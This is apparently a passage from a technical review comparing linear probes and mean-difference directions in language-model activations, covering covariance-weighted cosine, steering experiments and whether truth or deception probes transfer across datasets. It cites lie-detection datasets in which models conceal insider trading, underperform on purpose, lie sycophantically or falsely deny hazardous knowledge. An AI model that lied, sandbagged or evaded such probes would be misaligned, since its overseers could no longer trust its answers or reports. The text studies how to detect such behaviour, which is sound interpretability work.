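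The general way to convert a filter, such as a probe's weights, into an activation pattern is to multiply it by the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying (0.04, −0.18) by Σ gives (0.0076, 0), which points exactly along δ. Researchers usually compute the covariance over all the data rather than within each class. When the classes are equally large, this gives (0.0176, 0), which points in the same direction. The cosine of 0.22 between the discriminant and the mean difference is therefore not evidence that the methods found different concepts.

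The conversion is less reliable for probes trained on real data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but uses only the size of each entry in the pattern, because correlations between sources and the penalty on the weights can affect the entry's sign.

A high cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference can also be misleading. In our example, a probe with weights (0, 1) is useless because it reads only the noisy second number, but its pattern, (0.18, 0.04), has a cosine of 0.98 with δ. Computing the pattern multiplies the probe's weights by a covariance matrix, which stretches them towards the axes of greatest variance. If the mean difference also lies near those axes, many different probes will have patterns that resemble it, including useless ones.

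### Representation vectors and probe vectors

In a language model, much of the variation around a class average comes from the other things that a text is about. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe an activation as a sum of features:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The number zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, for example how much the text is about cats. The vector aᵢ, which they call the representation vector, is what the feature adds to the activation. To read the feature back out, one needs a probe vector bᵢ. Its score is

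bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

This score equals zᵢ if bᵢ · aᵢ is 1 and the probe vector bᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature's representation vector. The representation vectors do not have to be perpendicular to one another, and a feature's probe vector does not have to point the same way as its representation vector.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between these representation vectors is 0.8. A probe for "cat" that doesn't respond to "happy" must be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so it points along (1, −4/3). Its cosine with the representation vector for "cat" is 0.6. If the cosine between the two representation vectors were 0.98, the probe's cosine with the "cat" vector would be 0.2.

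If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, the mean difference for "cat" points along its representation vector. As other sources of noise shrink, the discriminant approaches the probe vector for "cat". The two methods then estimate different vectors, either of which could be called the direction for "cat". Garg and colleagues note similar confusion over sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations into features. Each autoencoder has one vector for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activation, and researchers have been unsure which is the true direction.

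If a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, some feature directions must overlap because there are too few perpendicular ones. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes can still read m features to a good approximation if no text contains more than k of them and the number of dimensions is on the order of k² log m. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

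They also prove that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular. Their construction starts from a set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1: one vector cᵢ for each feature, and two extra vectors p and q. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + tp and bᵢ = cᵢ + tq

Since p and q are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, bᵢ · aⱼ is almost the same as cᵢ · cⱼ, and the probes work nearly as well as before. But the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is now about 1 / (1 + t²), which is 0.1 for t = 3. The representation vectors of any two unrelated features have a cosine of about 0.9, because both contain the same large multiple of p.

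This proves that such arrangements are possible but leaves open whether training produces them. Limiting the vectors' lengths rules out the extreme cases. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and every probe is accurate to within ε, each feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of at least (1 − ε) / γ². If all lengths are at most 1, the two vectors must nearly coincide. Very long probe vectors are a disadvantage in real networks, because random noise in the activations affects the score in proportion to the probe's length. The vectors in the construction with t = 3 have length √10, so they would more than triple the effect of the noise compared with vectors of length 1.

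### How nuisance features enter each method

The researcher's choice of examples also affects the direction. A nuisance feature, such as the length or formality of a prompt, may vary along with the concept in the data. If we average the sum of features over each class and subtract, the mean difference becomes

δ = g_c a_c + Σⱼ gⱼaⱼ

where g_c is the gap between the two classes in the average strength of the target concept, and gⱼ the gap for another feature j. Every feature with a different average in the two sets of prompts enters the result. If the deceptive prompts in a dataset are also more formal than the honest ones, the "deception" vector contains formality.

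If the two sets of prompts differ in the concept and one nuisance feature, and the vectors for the two are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the mean difference and the concept's vector is 1 / √(1 + g²). Here g is the nuisance gap (the difference in the nuisance feature's average value between the two sets) divided by the concept's gap. If the nuisance gap is twice the concept's gap, the cosine is 0.45. Collecting more prompts of the same kind does not remove the nuisance gap, which comes from how the researchers chose or wrote the prompts.

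A probe handles the same feature differently. Take the two-dimensional example again, treat the second number as the nuisance feature, and let its average differ between the classes by g. The discriminant becomes

w ∝ (0.04 − 0.18g, g − 0.18)

The weight on the nuisance feature is g − 0.18. The gap g raises the weight because it makes the feature useful as evidence for the class, and the covariance of 0.18 lowers it because it makes the feature useful for cancelling noise. With no gap, the weight is −0.18 and the probe subtracts the feature. At a gap of 0.18, the two effects cancel and the weight is zero. Above 0.18, the weight is positive, so higher values of the nuisance feature raise the probe's score for the concept. For other variances, the weight is proportional to σ²g − c, where σ² is the variance of the concept's own coordinate within each class, c is that coordinate's covariance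 with the nuisance feature, and the concept's gap is 1.

A gap of 0.2 barely changes the mean difference, which becomes (1, 0.2) and has a cosine of 0.98 with (1, 0). But it changes the discriminant from (0.04, −0.18) to (0.004, 0.02), and the two have a cosine of −0.91. The gap is small compared with the concept's gap of 1, but it equals one standard deviation of the quiet nuisance feature. A small difference in how two training sets were put together can therefore make probes for the same concept point in nearly opposite directions, even when the mean differences are almost identical.

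Researchers can remove a nuisance feature from the mean difference by balancing the data so that the feature has the same average in both classes. They need to know about the feature and be able to measure it. Making the classes the same size is not enough, because that doesn't change the feature's average in either class. The mean difference from Bajwa and Poesio's paired prompts for deception, for example, still includes any difference in style between the honest and deceptive instructions.

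Balancing the averages does not remove the nuisance feature from the probe. With g = 0, the discriminant in our example still gives its largest weight to the second number. That weight would be zero only if the feature were also uncorrelated with the concept's coordinate within each class. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by choosing examples, but their choice cannot remove noise that the model itself adds to both coordinates. No dataset can separate a concept from a feature that is part of its definition. For example, deception always involves an intention to mislead, so a vector for deception will always include whatever represents that intention.

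### Stability when the training data change

Probe weights also vary more from sample to sample than mean differences do. The sampling error in a mean difference is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Multiplying the mean difference by Σ⁻¹ to get the discriminant makes the error largest along the directions with the least variance, and a language model's activations have thousands of low-variance directions. Errors in estimating Σ add further variation.

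Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the effect on the 150 Llama and Qwen probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from the models' written step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a second run of the same question, in which the model was told to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Across 9,120 questions per model, an average of 17% of activations per task were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

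They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar of the five weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. The corresponding median was 0.99 in both models for the probes' patterns and for the mean differences. The changes in the weights had little effect on accuracy. A typical probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 across the five groups.

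Even 0.82 overstates how well the probe weights agree, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions. Agreement between probe weights was much lower, at most 0.37, in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, where the two halves of the data had no topics in common. Mean differences agreed better than probe weights in all eleven combinations of model and language, but in four of them the 95% interval for the gap in agreement included zero.

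The figure of 0.99 for patterns is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying by a covariance matrix brings vectors closer together whether or not they detect the same thing, as in the example of the useless probe with weights (0, 1). The 0.99 for mean differences doesn't have this problem, since it involves no such multiplication. However, a mean difference can also be stable because it contains the same nuisance feature every time.

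An activation's position in the chain of reasoning could affect the directions found in this study, because earlier activations were more likely to be recovering. The researchers made the classes equally large by discarding failed activations, but this does not balance the positions. To check whether position could explain the probes' success, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes, which could learn only how the success rate depends on position. These control probes had an average AUROC of 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen at the main layers, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes. The real probes must therefore use more than position, but the mean differences may still partly reflect it.

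Also, a stable direction may not be useful for changing the model. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by subtracting half the average failed activation from the average recovering one. Rotating Llama's activation towards the direction for each question raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

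### Where probing and steering work best

If a discriminant is a filter and a mean difference is a pattern, the discriminant should be better for detecting a concept and the mean difference better for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this prediction on a whole family of directions between the two:

w(r) ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹δ

As in the two-dimensional example, a small r gives a vector close to the discriminant, and a large r gives the mean difference. The experiment used thirteen values of r, from a thousandth to a thousand times the average within-class variance, and also included the mean difference itself. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews.

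For probing, they measured AUROC on examples not used to compute the directions. For steering, they added each direction to the activations and measured how much this raised the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, or of positive words relative to negative ones. Adding a larger multiple of a direction has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same average amount.

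Probing worked best when r was near the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when r was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. At the same level of disruption, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, using a smaller family of six directions. For each combination, they found the range of directions that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, once for probing and once for steering. In 59 of the 60, the steering range lay closer to the mean difference than the probing range did. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of these, and in the other four they overlapped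 but the steering range extended further towards the mean difference. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. The result is therefore not specific to one layer, although the 60 combinations are not independent, because neighbouring layers of the same model share most of their contents.

A direction's cosine with the mean difference was a good guide to how well it steered. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's steering effect by multiplying this cosine by the strength of push that the limit on disruption allowed. Across the directions in each family, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46. A low cosine indicated a weaker steering vector in most cases, even though the same vector was an excellent detector.

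The results for sentiment were less clear. In the main experiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, the steering effect of the direction at the average variance fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing.

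The methods differed less for a third concept, whether a model could answer a factual question. Sadeghi and Becker built directions for this concept and steered towards "unknown" to make the model say "I don't know" more often. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the mean difference raised this rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, compared with 32 for the probe. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma.

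The study computed discriminants from a formula instead of training probes, and it had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. With so few examples, Σ has no inverse, so the exact discriminant can't be computed. At small r, the family instead gives the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes. A logistic regression probe might find a different direction. For truthfulness, the directions and the tests also came from the same benchmark, so the results may not hold for other kinds of true and false statements.

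The mean difference is not always a clean estimate of a concept either. In Gemma, the mean differences had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding them to the activations still steered the model. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the mean difference that neither detects the concept nor steers the model. This component lengthens the vector, which lowers its cosine with every other direction in the family. Based on its cosine with the mean difference, the direction at ten times the average variance should have had 53% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in Gemma, but the measured effect was 107%.

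## What cosine predicts when probes are compared across datasets

Researchers also use cosine to compare probes of the same type trained on different datasets. If a probe for factual errors and a probe for flattering lies point in different directions, the model might represent the two kinds of falsehood separately. Ordinary cosines between such probes are often near zero, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that language models have no general representation of truth. But two probes with a cosine near zero can rank statements almost identically, because most of their weights may lie along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Other pairs with equally low cosines detect different things. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations helps distinguish these cases.

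### Truth probes on ten datasets

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trains logistic regression probes on ten datasets, mainly at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, where each activation vector has 8,192 numbers. Five of the datasets cover definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (facts within an invented world) and ethical truth. For all but the ethical one, a language model wrote true statements and then made them false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong fact. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting a single sign of falsehood. Three more datasets come from earlier honesty tests, in which a model conceals insider trading, underperforms on purpose or lies while playing a role.

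The researchers built the remaining two datasets themselves. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again, adding a short biography of a user with scientific expertise who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user asked the same question but preferred the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A user who gives that instruction expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

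Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five basic types of truth also worked well on one another's data; the definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer was also poor in the opposite direction. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the basic types.

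An AUROC of 0.28 is worse than guessing, but reversing the probe's scores would turn it into 0.72. The score falls below 0.5 because a "lie" in the expectation-inverted data is a literally true statement, so a probe that partly detects literal truth learns it with the opposite sign. The two kinds of probe may therefore still have something in common, despite the low AUROC.

The poor transfer to sycophantic lying comes partly from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the basic types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The cosine between the two kinds of probe was also higher in the base models. In two Qwen models, the researchers found a similar change in cosine only after they increased the penalty on the probes' weights.

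### The covariance-weighted cosine

To explain these results, the researchers compared the probes' weights by what they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. The covariance-weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples.

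Suppose activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 1 and the others with a variance of 0.0001. Two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1. But the second and third coordinates barely change across examples, so the large weights on them hardly affect the scores. The covariance-weighted cosine is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.0001), or about 0.999, and the probes rank the examples in almost the same order.

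Training can easily produce such weights. A weight on an idle coordinate barely affects the scores, so the labels barely constrain it, and the researchers used a penalty too weak to shrink it much. They estimated that the activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The ordinary cosine counts the thousands of remaining dimensions as much as the ones that matter.

The covariance-weighted cosine also stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. Changing every activation h to Bh turns the covariance into BΣBᵀ, which cancels the factors of B⁻ᵀ that the probe weights pick up. The numerator is then

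(B⁻ᵀa)ᵀ (BΣBᵀ) (B⁻ᵀb) = aᵀΣb

and the denominator is unchanged for the same reason. This works only when both vectors are probes. The better-known Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two data points are, uses Σ⁻¹ because displacements between points transform in the opposite way.

For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained a probe on one and measured its AUROC on the other. They compared this AUROC with the cosine between that probe and one trained on the test dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, so a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs. The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56 but a squared rank correlation of 0.75, so its fit was poor partly because the relationship was not linear.

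The ordinary cosine was near zero between the definitional and empirical probes, which transferred almost perfectly, and also between the sycophancy and definitional probes, which did not. The covariance-weighted cosine was high for the first pair and low for the second. The first pair's ordinary cosine was low because of dimensions in which the data barely vary, whereas the second pair scored the statements differently. Even a strongly negative cosine can be misleading. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two discriminants have a cosine of −0.91 but a covariance-weighted cosine of +0.33 on the data without the nuisance gap.

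The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes depends on the dataset used to compute Σ, because activations may vary little along a direction in one dataset and a great deal along it in another. A single cosine therefore can't describe how the two probes relate on all data.

### Why transfer follows a straight line

In June 2026, three of the same researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, extended the result and derived it mathematically in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They used 24 datasets: ten on truth, six on gender and eight on general language tasks such as classifying a text's sentiment or topic. They tested three models, and four layers of the largest. The R² of the covariance-weighted cosine was above 0.93 in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject. For the ordinary cosine, it ranged from 0.06 on the general tasks to 0.72 on gender.

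Their derivation starts from how well a probe w, trained elsewhere, separates the two classes in the test data. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ_w the covariance within the classes. The separation is

s = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

This is the gap between the classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class.

The next step converts s into AUROC. Take the score of a random positive example and subtract the score of a random negative one. If scores are normally distributed within each class, this difference is also normal. Its average is w · δ and its variance is 2wᵀΣ_w w, because the two examples each contribute noise. AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive, so

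AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The covariance-weighted cosine can also be written in terms of s. When the classes are equally large, the total covariance is

Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ

because the gap between the class averages adds to the variation within them. As the reference probe, take the best discriminant for the test data, Σ_w⁻¹δ, and call its own separation z. Substituting both into the definition of the cosine gives

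cos_Σ = (s / z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

If the reference probe separates the classes very well, z is large and the formula approaches

cos_Σ = s / √(4 + s²)

AUROC and the covariance-weighted cosine are now both S-shaped functions of s, rising steeply near s = 0 and levelling off when s is large. Their bends are similar, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line, with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.564, at its centre. The values below are calculated from the formulas.

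| Separation s | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

Under the same formulas, the expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 on basic types of truth corresponds to a covariance-weighted cosine of about −0.4, and the AUROC of 0.55 for the basic-truth probe on expectation-inverted data corresponds to about +0.1. The two kinds of probe therefore give negatively correlated scores on ordinary statements and almost uncorrelated scores on statements by a supposedly dishonest speaker.

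The limiting formula, s / √(4 + s²), is the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. If a reference probe separates the classes perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so another probe's correlation with those scores is close to its correlation with the labels. This correlation tracks AUROC because both measure how well a probe's scores match the labels.

In these experiments the match was almost guaranteed. The average separation z for the truth data in Llama-70B was 285 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for real statements. Ying and colleagues computed z, the reference probe and Σ on half of each dataset, at most about 2,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually separate even randomly labelled groups perfectly. The cosine then measures how well the probe being compared with the reference does on that half of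 the data, and the researchers used it to predict how well that probe does on the other half.

So the R² of 0.98 is little evidence of how the model represents truth. But comparing it with the result for the ordinary cosine, which ignores the covariance, does show that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes agree, since its R² was as low as 0.06 for the same weights. Correcting for the variance of each coordinate separately still gave an R² of only 0.44 on the truth data and 0.002 on the general tasks, because this correction ignores correlations between coordinates.

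The covariance-weighted cosine also saves no labelling, because training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset. Those same examples could be used to measure the first probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest that future work could find the reference direction without them.

### Where the prediction fails

The straight line depends on the reference probe being close to the best discriminant. When Ying and colleagues used mean differences instead, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. A mean difference can detect a concept poorly, and when it does, correlation with its scores no longer approximates correlation with the labels. The theorem therefore does not justify treating a covariance-weighted cosine between two mean differences as a measure of how well they transfer. This matters because persona and steering vectors are usually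 mean differences.

Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance lowered R² to 0.83. The cosine then equals s/z, which rises linearly with s, while AUROC levels off.

Weak class separation causes a different problem, because two probes can have a high cosine with each other and both detect the concept badly. If the separation z is 1, even the best discriminant has an AUROC of only 0.76, although its cosine with itself is 1. On artificial data with z between 0.1 and 2, each group of examples followed its own line, and a single line through all of them had an R² of only 0.67.

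Class imbalance also changes the slope. If a share p of the examples is positive, the ¼ in the formulas becomes p(1 − p), which makes AUROC rise faster with the cosine when positives are rare. R² fell to 0.84 when Ying and colleagues mixed artificial datasets with p ranging from 0.5 to 0.004. Deception would probably be rare in a deployed model, so thresholds based on balanced data would not apply there.

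On the truth data from layer 33 of Llama-70B, the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56 in the February paper but only 0.44 in the June paper. The covariance-weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98 in both. Neither paper explains the drop, but it may come from the amount of training data. The February study used five-fold cross-validation, which trains each probe on four fifths of the data, while the June study trained on half. Fewer examples would make the probe's weights less certain on dimensions where the activations vary little, adding noise to the ordinary cosine with little effect on the weighted one. This explanation fits the figures, but no one has tested it by varying only the amount of training data.

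Covariance weighting also raises the agreement expected by chance. In Llama-70B, the ordinary cosine between two random probes typically has a magnitude of 0.011, but with 100 effective dimensions their covariance-weighted cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. Chance agreement can be much higher on a particular dataset. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried 1,000 random directions on a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. At the middle layer, the top 2.5% of these directions had AUROCs above 0.926. In a balanced dataset, an AUROC of 0.926 would correspond to a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.71 with a near-perfect reference probe.

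Two probes can agree on a dataset for reasons unrelated to the concept. Nearly all the lies in the same dataset say something like "I do not know", so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge ranks the lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-plays in which the model pretended to be ignorant. It flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. Among lies and honest replies with identical wording, its AUROC was 0.712, which is within the range of random directions. A high covariance-weighted cosine between this direction and a good lie detector would therefore show only that both respond to features that are correlated in that dataset.

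### Evidence for general and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that a model can contain both general truth directions, which work for every type of truth, and specific ones, which work for only one or a few. It offers three kinds of evidence.

A single probe trained jointly on all ten datasets did about as well on each of them as the best probe trained on one dataset. So there is a direction that detects both sycophantic lying and ordinary falsehood, even though probes trained on either one fail on the other. Poor transfer between two datasets does not rule out such a direction, because training on only one of them doesn't select for it.

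For the second kind of evidence, the researchers adapted a method of repeated projection from *Null It Out* (2020). After training a probe with weights w, one removes the component along w from every activation,

h → h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

and trains a new probe on what remains. Repeating this produces a series of perpendicular directions. The researchers first did it with probes trained on all ten datasets together, and the first five directions were accurate on all of them. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these general directions, and others that several datasets shared, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the new probes were accurate on their own dataset and near chance on the others.

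A single representation of truth could produce five accurate, perpendicular directions, even though they may look like five separate representations. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, studied how to remove gender from word vectors. Repeated projection took 10 to 15 rounds to make gender unreadable by a linear classifier, while removing the component along the mean difference took only one.

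*LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the class averages differ. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation, so when those averages are equal, every class gets the same average score. Suppose the probes are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the original mean difference. Projecting out each probe removes only 9% of the original mean difference's squared length, so 55% remains after five rounds, and the next probe can still find a signal. The number of accurate directions is therefore better evidence of how far the probes tilt away from the mean difference than of how many representations the model has.

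The third kind of evidence uses the erasure method from the same work, also called LEACE, which makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers erased one of the five basic types of truth and retrained all the probes. The probe for the erased type fell to chance accuracy. Probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data, but many no longer transferred. Which transfers failed depended on the erased type.

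This is better evidence against a single truth direction. If the mean differences for every type of truth lay along the same line, erasing it for one type would have equalised the class averages for all of them, and every probe would have fallen to chance. So the mean differences must point in at least slightly different directions. They could still be very similar, because a discriminant can use a small remaining difference if the activations vary little along it. That remaining difference could also come from an accidental feature of one dataset, such as a pattern in how a language model wrote the false statements, rather than from truth.

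### Whether a joint probe shows a shared encoding

An accurate joint probe could be just a sum of unrelated directions. Suppose a model represents ten types of truth along ten perpendicular directions. In the data for each type, the true and false statements differ by 10 units along that type's direction, and activations have a standard deviation of 1 along all ten. A probe for one type performs at chance on the others, with an AUROC of 0.5.

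Summing the ten directions gives a joint probe. On any one type, the gap between true and false statements is still 10. The noise from all ten directions adds up to a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so the separation s is 10 / √10, which is also 3.16. That gives an AUROC of 0.987 on every type. The joint probe works on all ten types even though its cosine with each specific direction is only 0.32 and the model has no general representation of truth.

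An accurate joint probe therefore does not establish a shared encoding. The researchers mention this possibility, but only to explain their steering results. This caveat applies most clearly to sycophantic lying, where the evidence for a general direction comes mainly from probes trained on data that included sycophantic examples.

Transfer between separately trained probes is harder to explain this way. The definitional probe was not trained on empirical statements, so training could not have added an empirical direction to its weights. Its AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements means the two datasets share a feature the probe detects. That feature might be something other than truth, because the same language model wrote both datasets with the same instructions for making statements false.

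*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a clear example of this confusion. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they consistently ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0) when the statements contained "not". They may have detected whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, without accounting for the negation. Probes trained on the same data handled negation well in the middle layers, so a conclusion about shared directions at one layer may not hold at another.

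A more direct test of a joint probe is to leave one dataset out of training. If the probe is a sum of specific directions rather than a general one, it should fail on a type of lie that was not in its training data. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test with six datasets and Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others, and probes trained on five averaged 0.85 on the sixth. Leaving out the denials of hazardous knowledge raised the 0.85 to 0.915. More varied training data seems to help a probe find something general, but it could also help by covering more of the specific directions that a new dataset uses.

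Pooling data does not always help. Al Zami and colleagues also computed deception directions from role-plays in response to 150 questions, which they divided into ten families. A direction based on all the questions had an average AUROC of 0.881 on the lie datasets, while the best single family gave 0.911. They contrast this with the February result, but the two results are compatible because their directions were mean differences. Training a joint probe can find weights that work on every dataset at once, whereas a mean difference only averages across the families.

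*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that detecting different kinds of deception requires specialised probes. In its experiments, the system prompt used to create the training data affected a probe's performance more than any other choice, and the best prompt varied by dataset. Using specialised probes is good practical advice for choosing between probes trained with a single prompt. But the best probe can vary by dataset even if the model has a general deception direction, because a specialised probe can also use features that help only on its dataset.

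### Steering along general and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also tests whether the directions affect the model's answers. The experiment uses Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as two people's names. It adds a fixed multiple of one direction at layer 15 and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

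Adding the general direction lowered this difference by 0.07 on average, while the 14 specific directions raised it by an average of 0.05. These changes are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 0.93 and 1.05 respectively. The helpful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but had a larger effect on the wrong one.

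One would expect this pattern if the general direction were a sum of specific ones. The specific direction for sycophantic lying worsened the answers even more than the general direction did, so a sum that includes it could do harm even though most of its parts help. The researchers also note that the test favoured specific directions, because it measured factual knowledge and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction might do better on a test that included sycophantic questions.

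All of these directions were probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found steer the model towards true answers much less effectively than mean differences do. So a general truth representation could exist and influence the model even if adding the joint probe's weights does not help. Distinguishing a shared encoding from a sum of specific ones requires interventions on the activations that do not depend on a single probe's weights, such as experiments on whole cones of truth directions.

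## Intervention experiments on subspaces and cones

Researchers have intervened on whole sets of directions to find out whether a model has one truth direction or several. They have found up to five perpendicular vectors, and in one case more than 800, that push a model towards the same behaviour. This suggests that a concept can have many directions, although a search for effective vectors can also find ones that the model does not normally use.

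### Lines, subspaces and cones

If a model represents a concept along a single line, every method that finds the line and gets the sign right returns the same direction, so the cosine between two correct answers is 1. If the concept instead occupies a k-dimensional subspace and any direction in it counts as correct, the cosine between two randomly chosen answers averages zero and has a typical magnitude of 1/√k. That magnitude is 0.71 for a plane and 0.45 for five dimensions, so a cosine of −0.5 would be unsurprising.

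*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes a two-dimensional case in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mean difference between true and false affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.42 with the mean difference for negated statements. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. The sum of the two directions also worked on negated statements, with an AUROC of 0.95. If the two vectors are equally long, each has a cosine of 0.54 with their sum. Two mean differences for truth can therefore have a negative cosine even when one direction separates true from false statements of both kinds.

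A concept cone has several edges, v₁ to vₖ, each of which controls the concept. The cone contains every combination λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ with no negative coefficients, and the claim is that all these combinations control the concept too. If so, and if the edges are perpendicular, two directions that both control the concept can have any cosine from 0 to 1, and any two edges have a cosine of 0.

One way to test a cone is to draw each coefficient at random between 0 and 1, so that it averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3. If the cone has k orthogonal edges of length 1 and k is large, the dot product of two random combinations is about k/4 and their squared lengths are about k/3, so their cosine is about 0.75. A random combination also has a cosine of about 0.87 with the centre line of the cone, where all the coefficients are equal. In two dimensions, the cosine between two random combinations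 averages 0.84. These calculations show that this sampling mostly tests the middle of the cone.

### Days of the week

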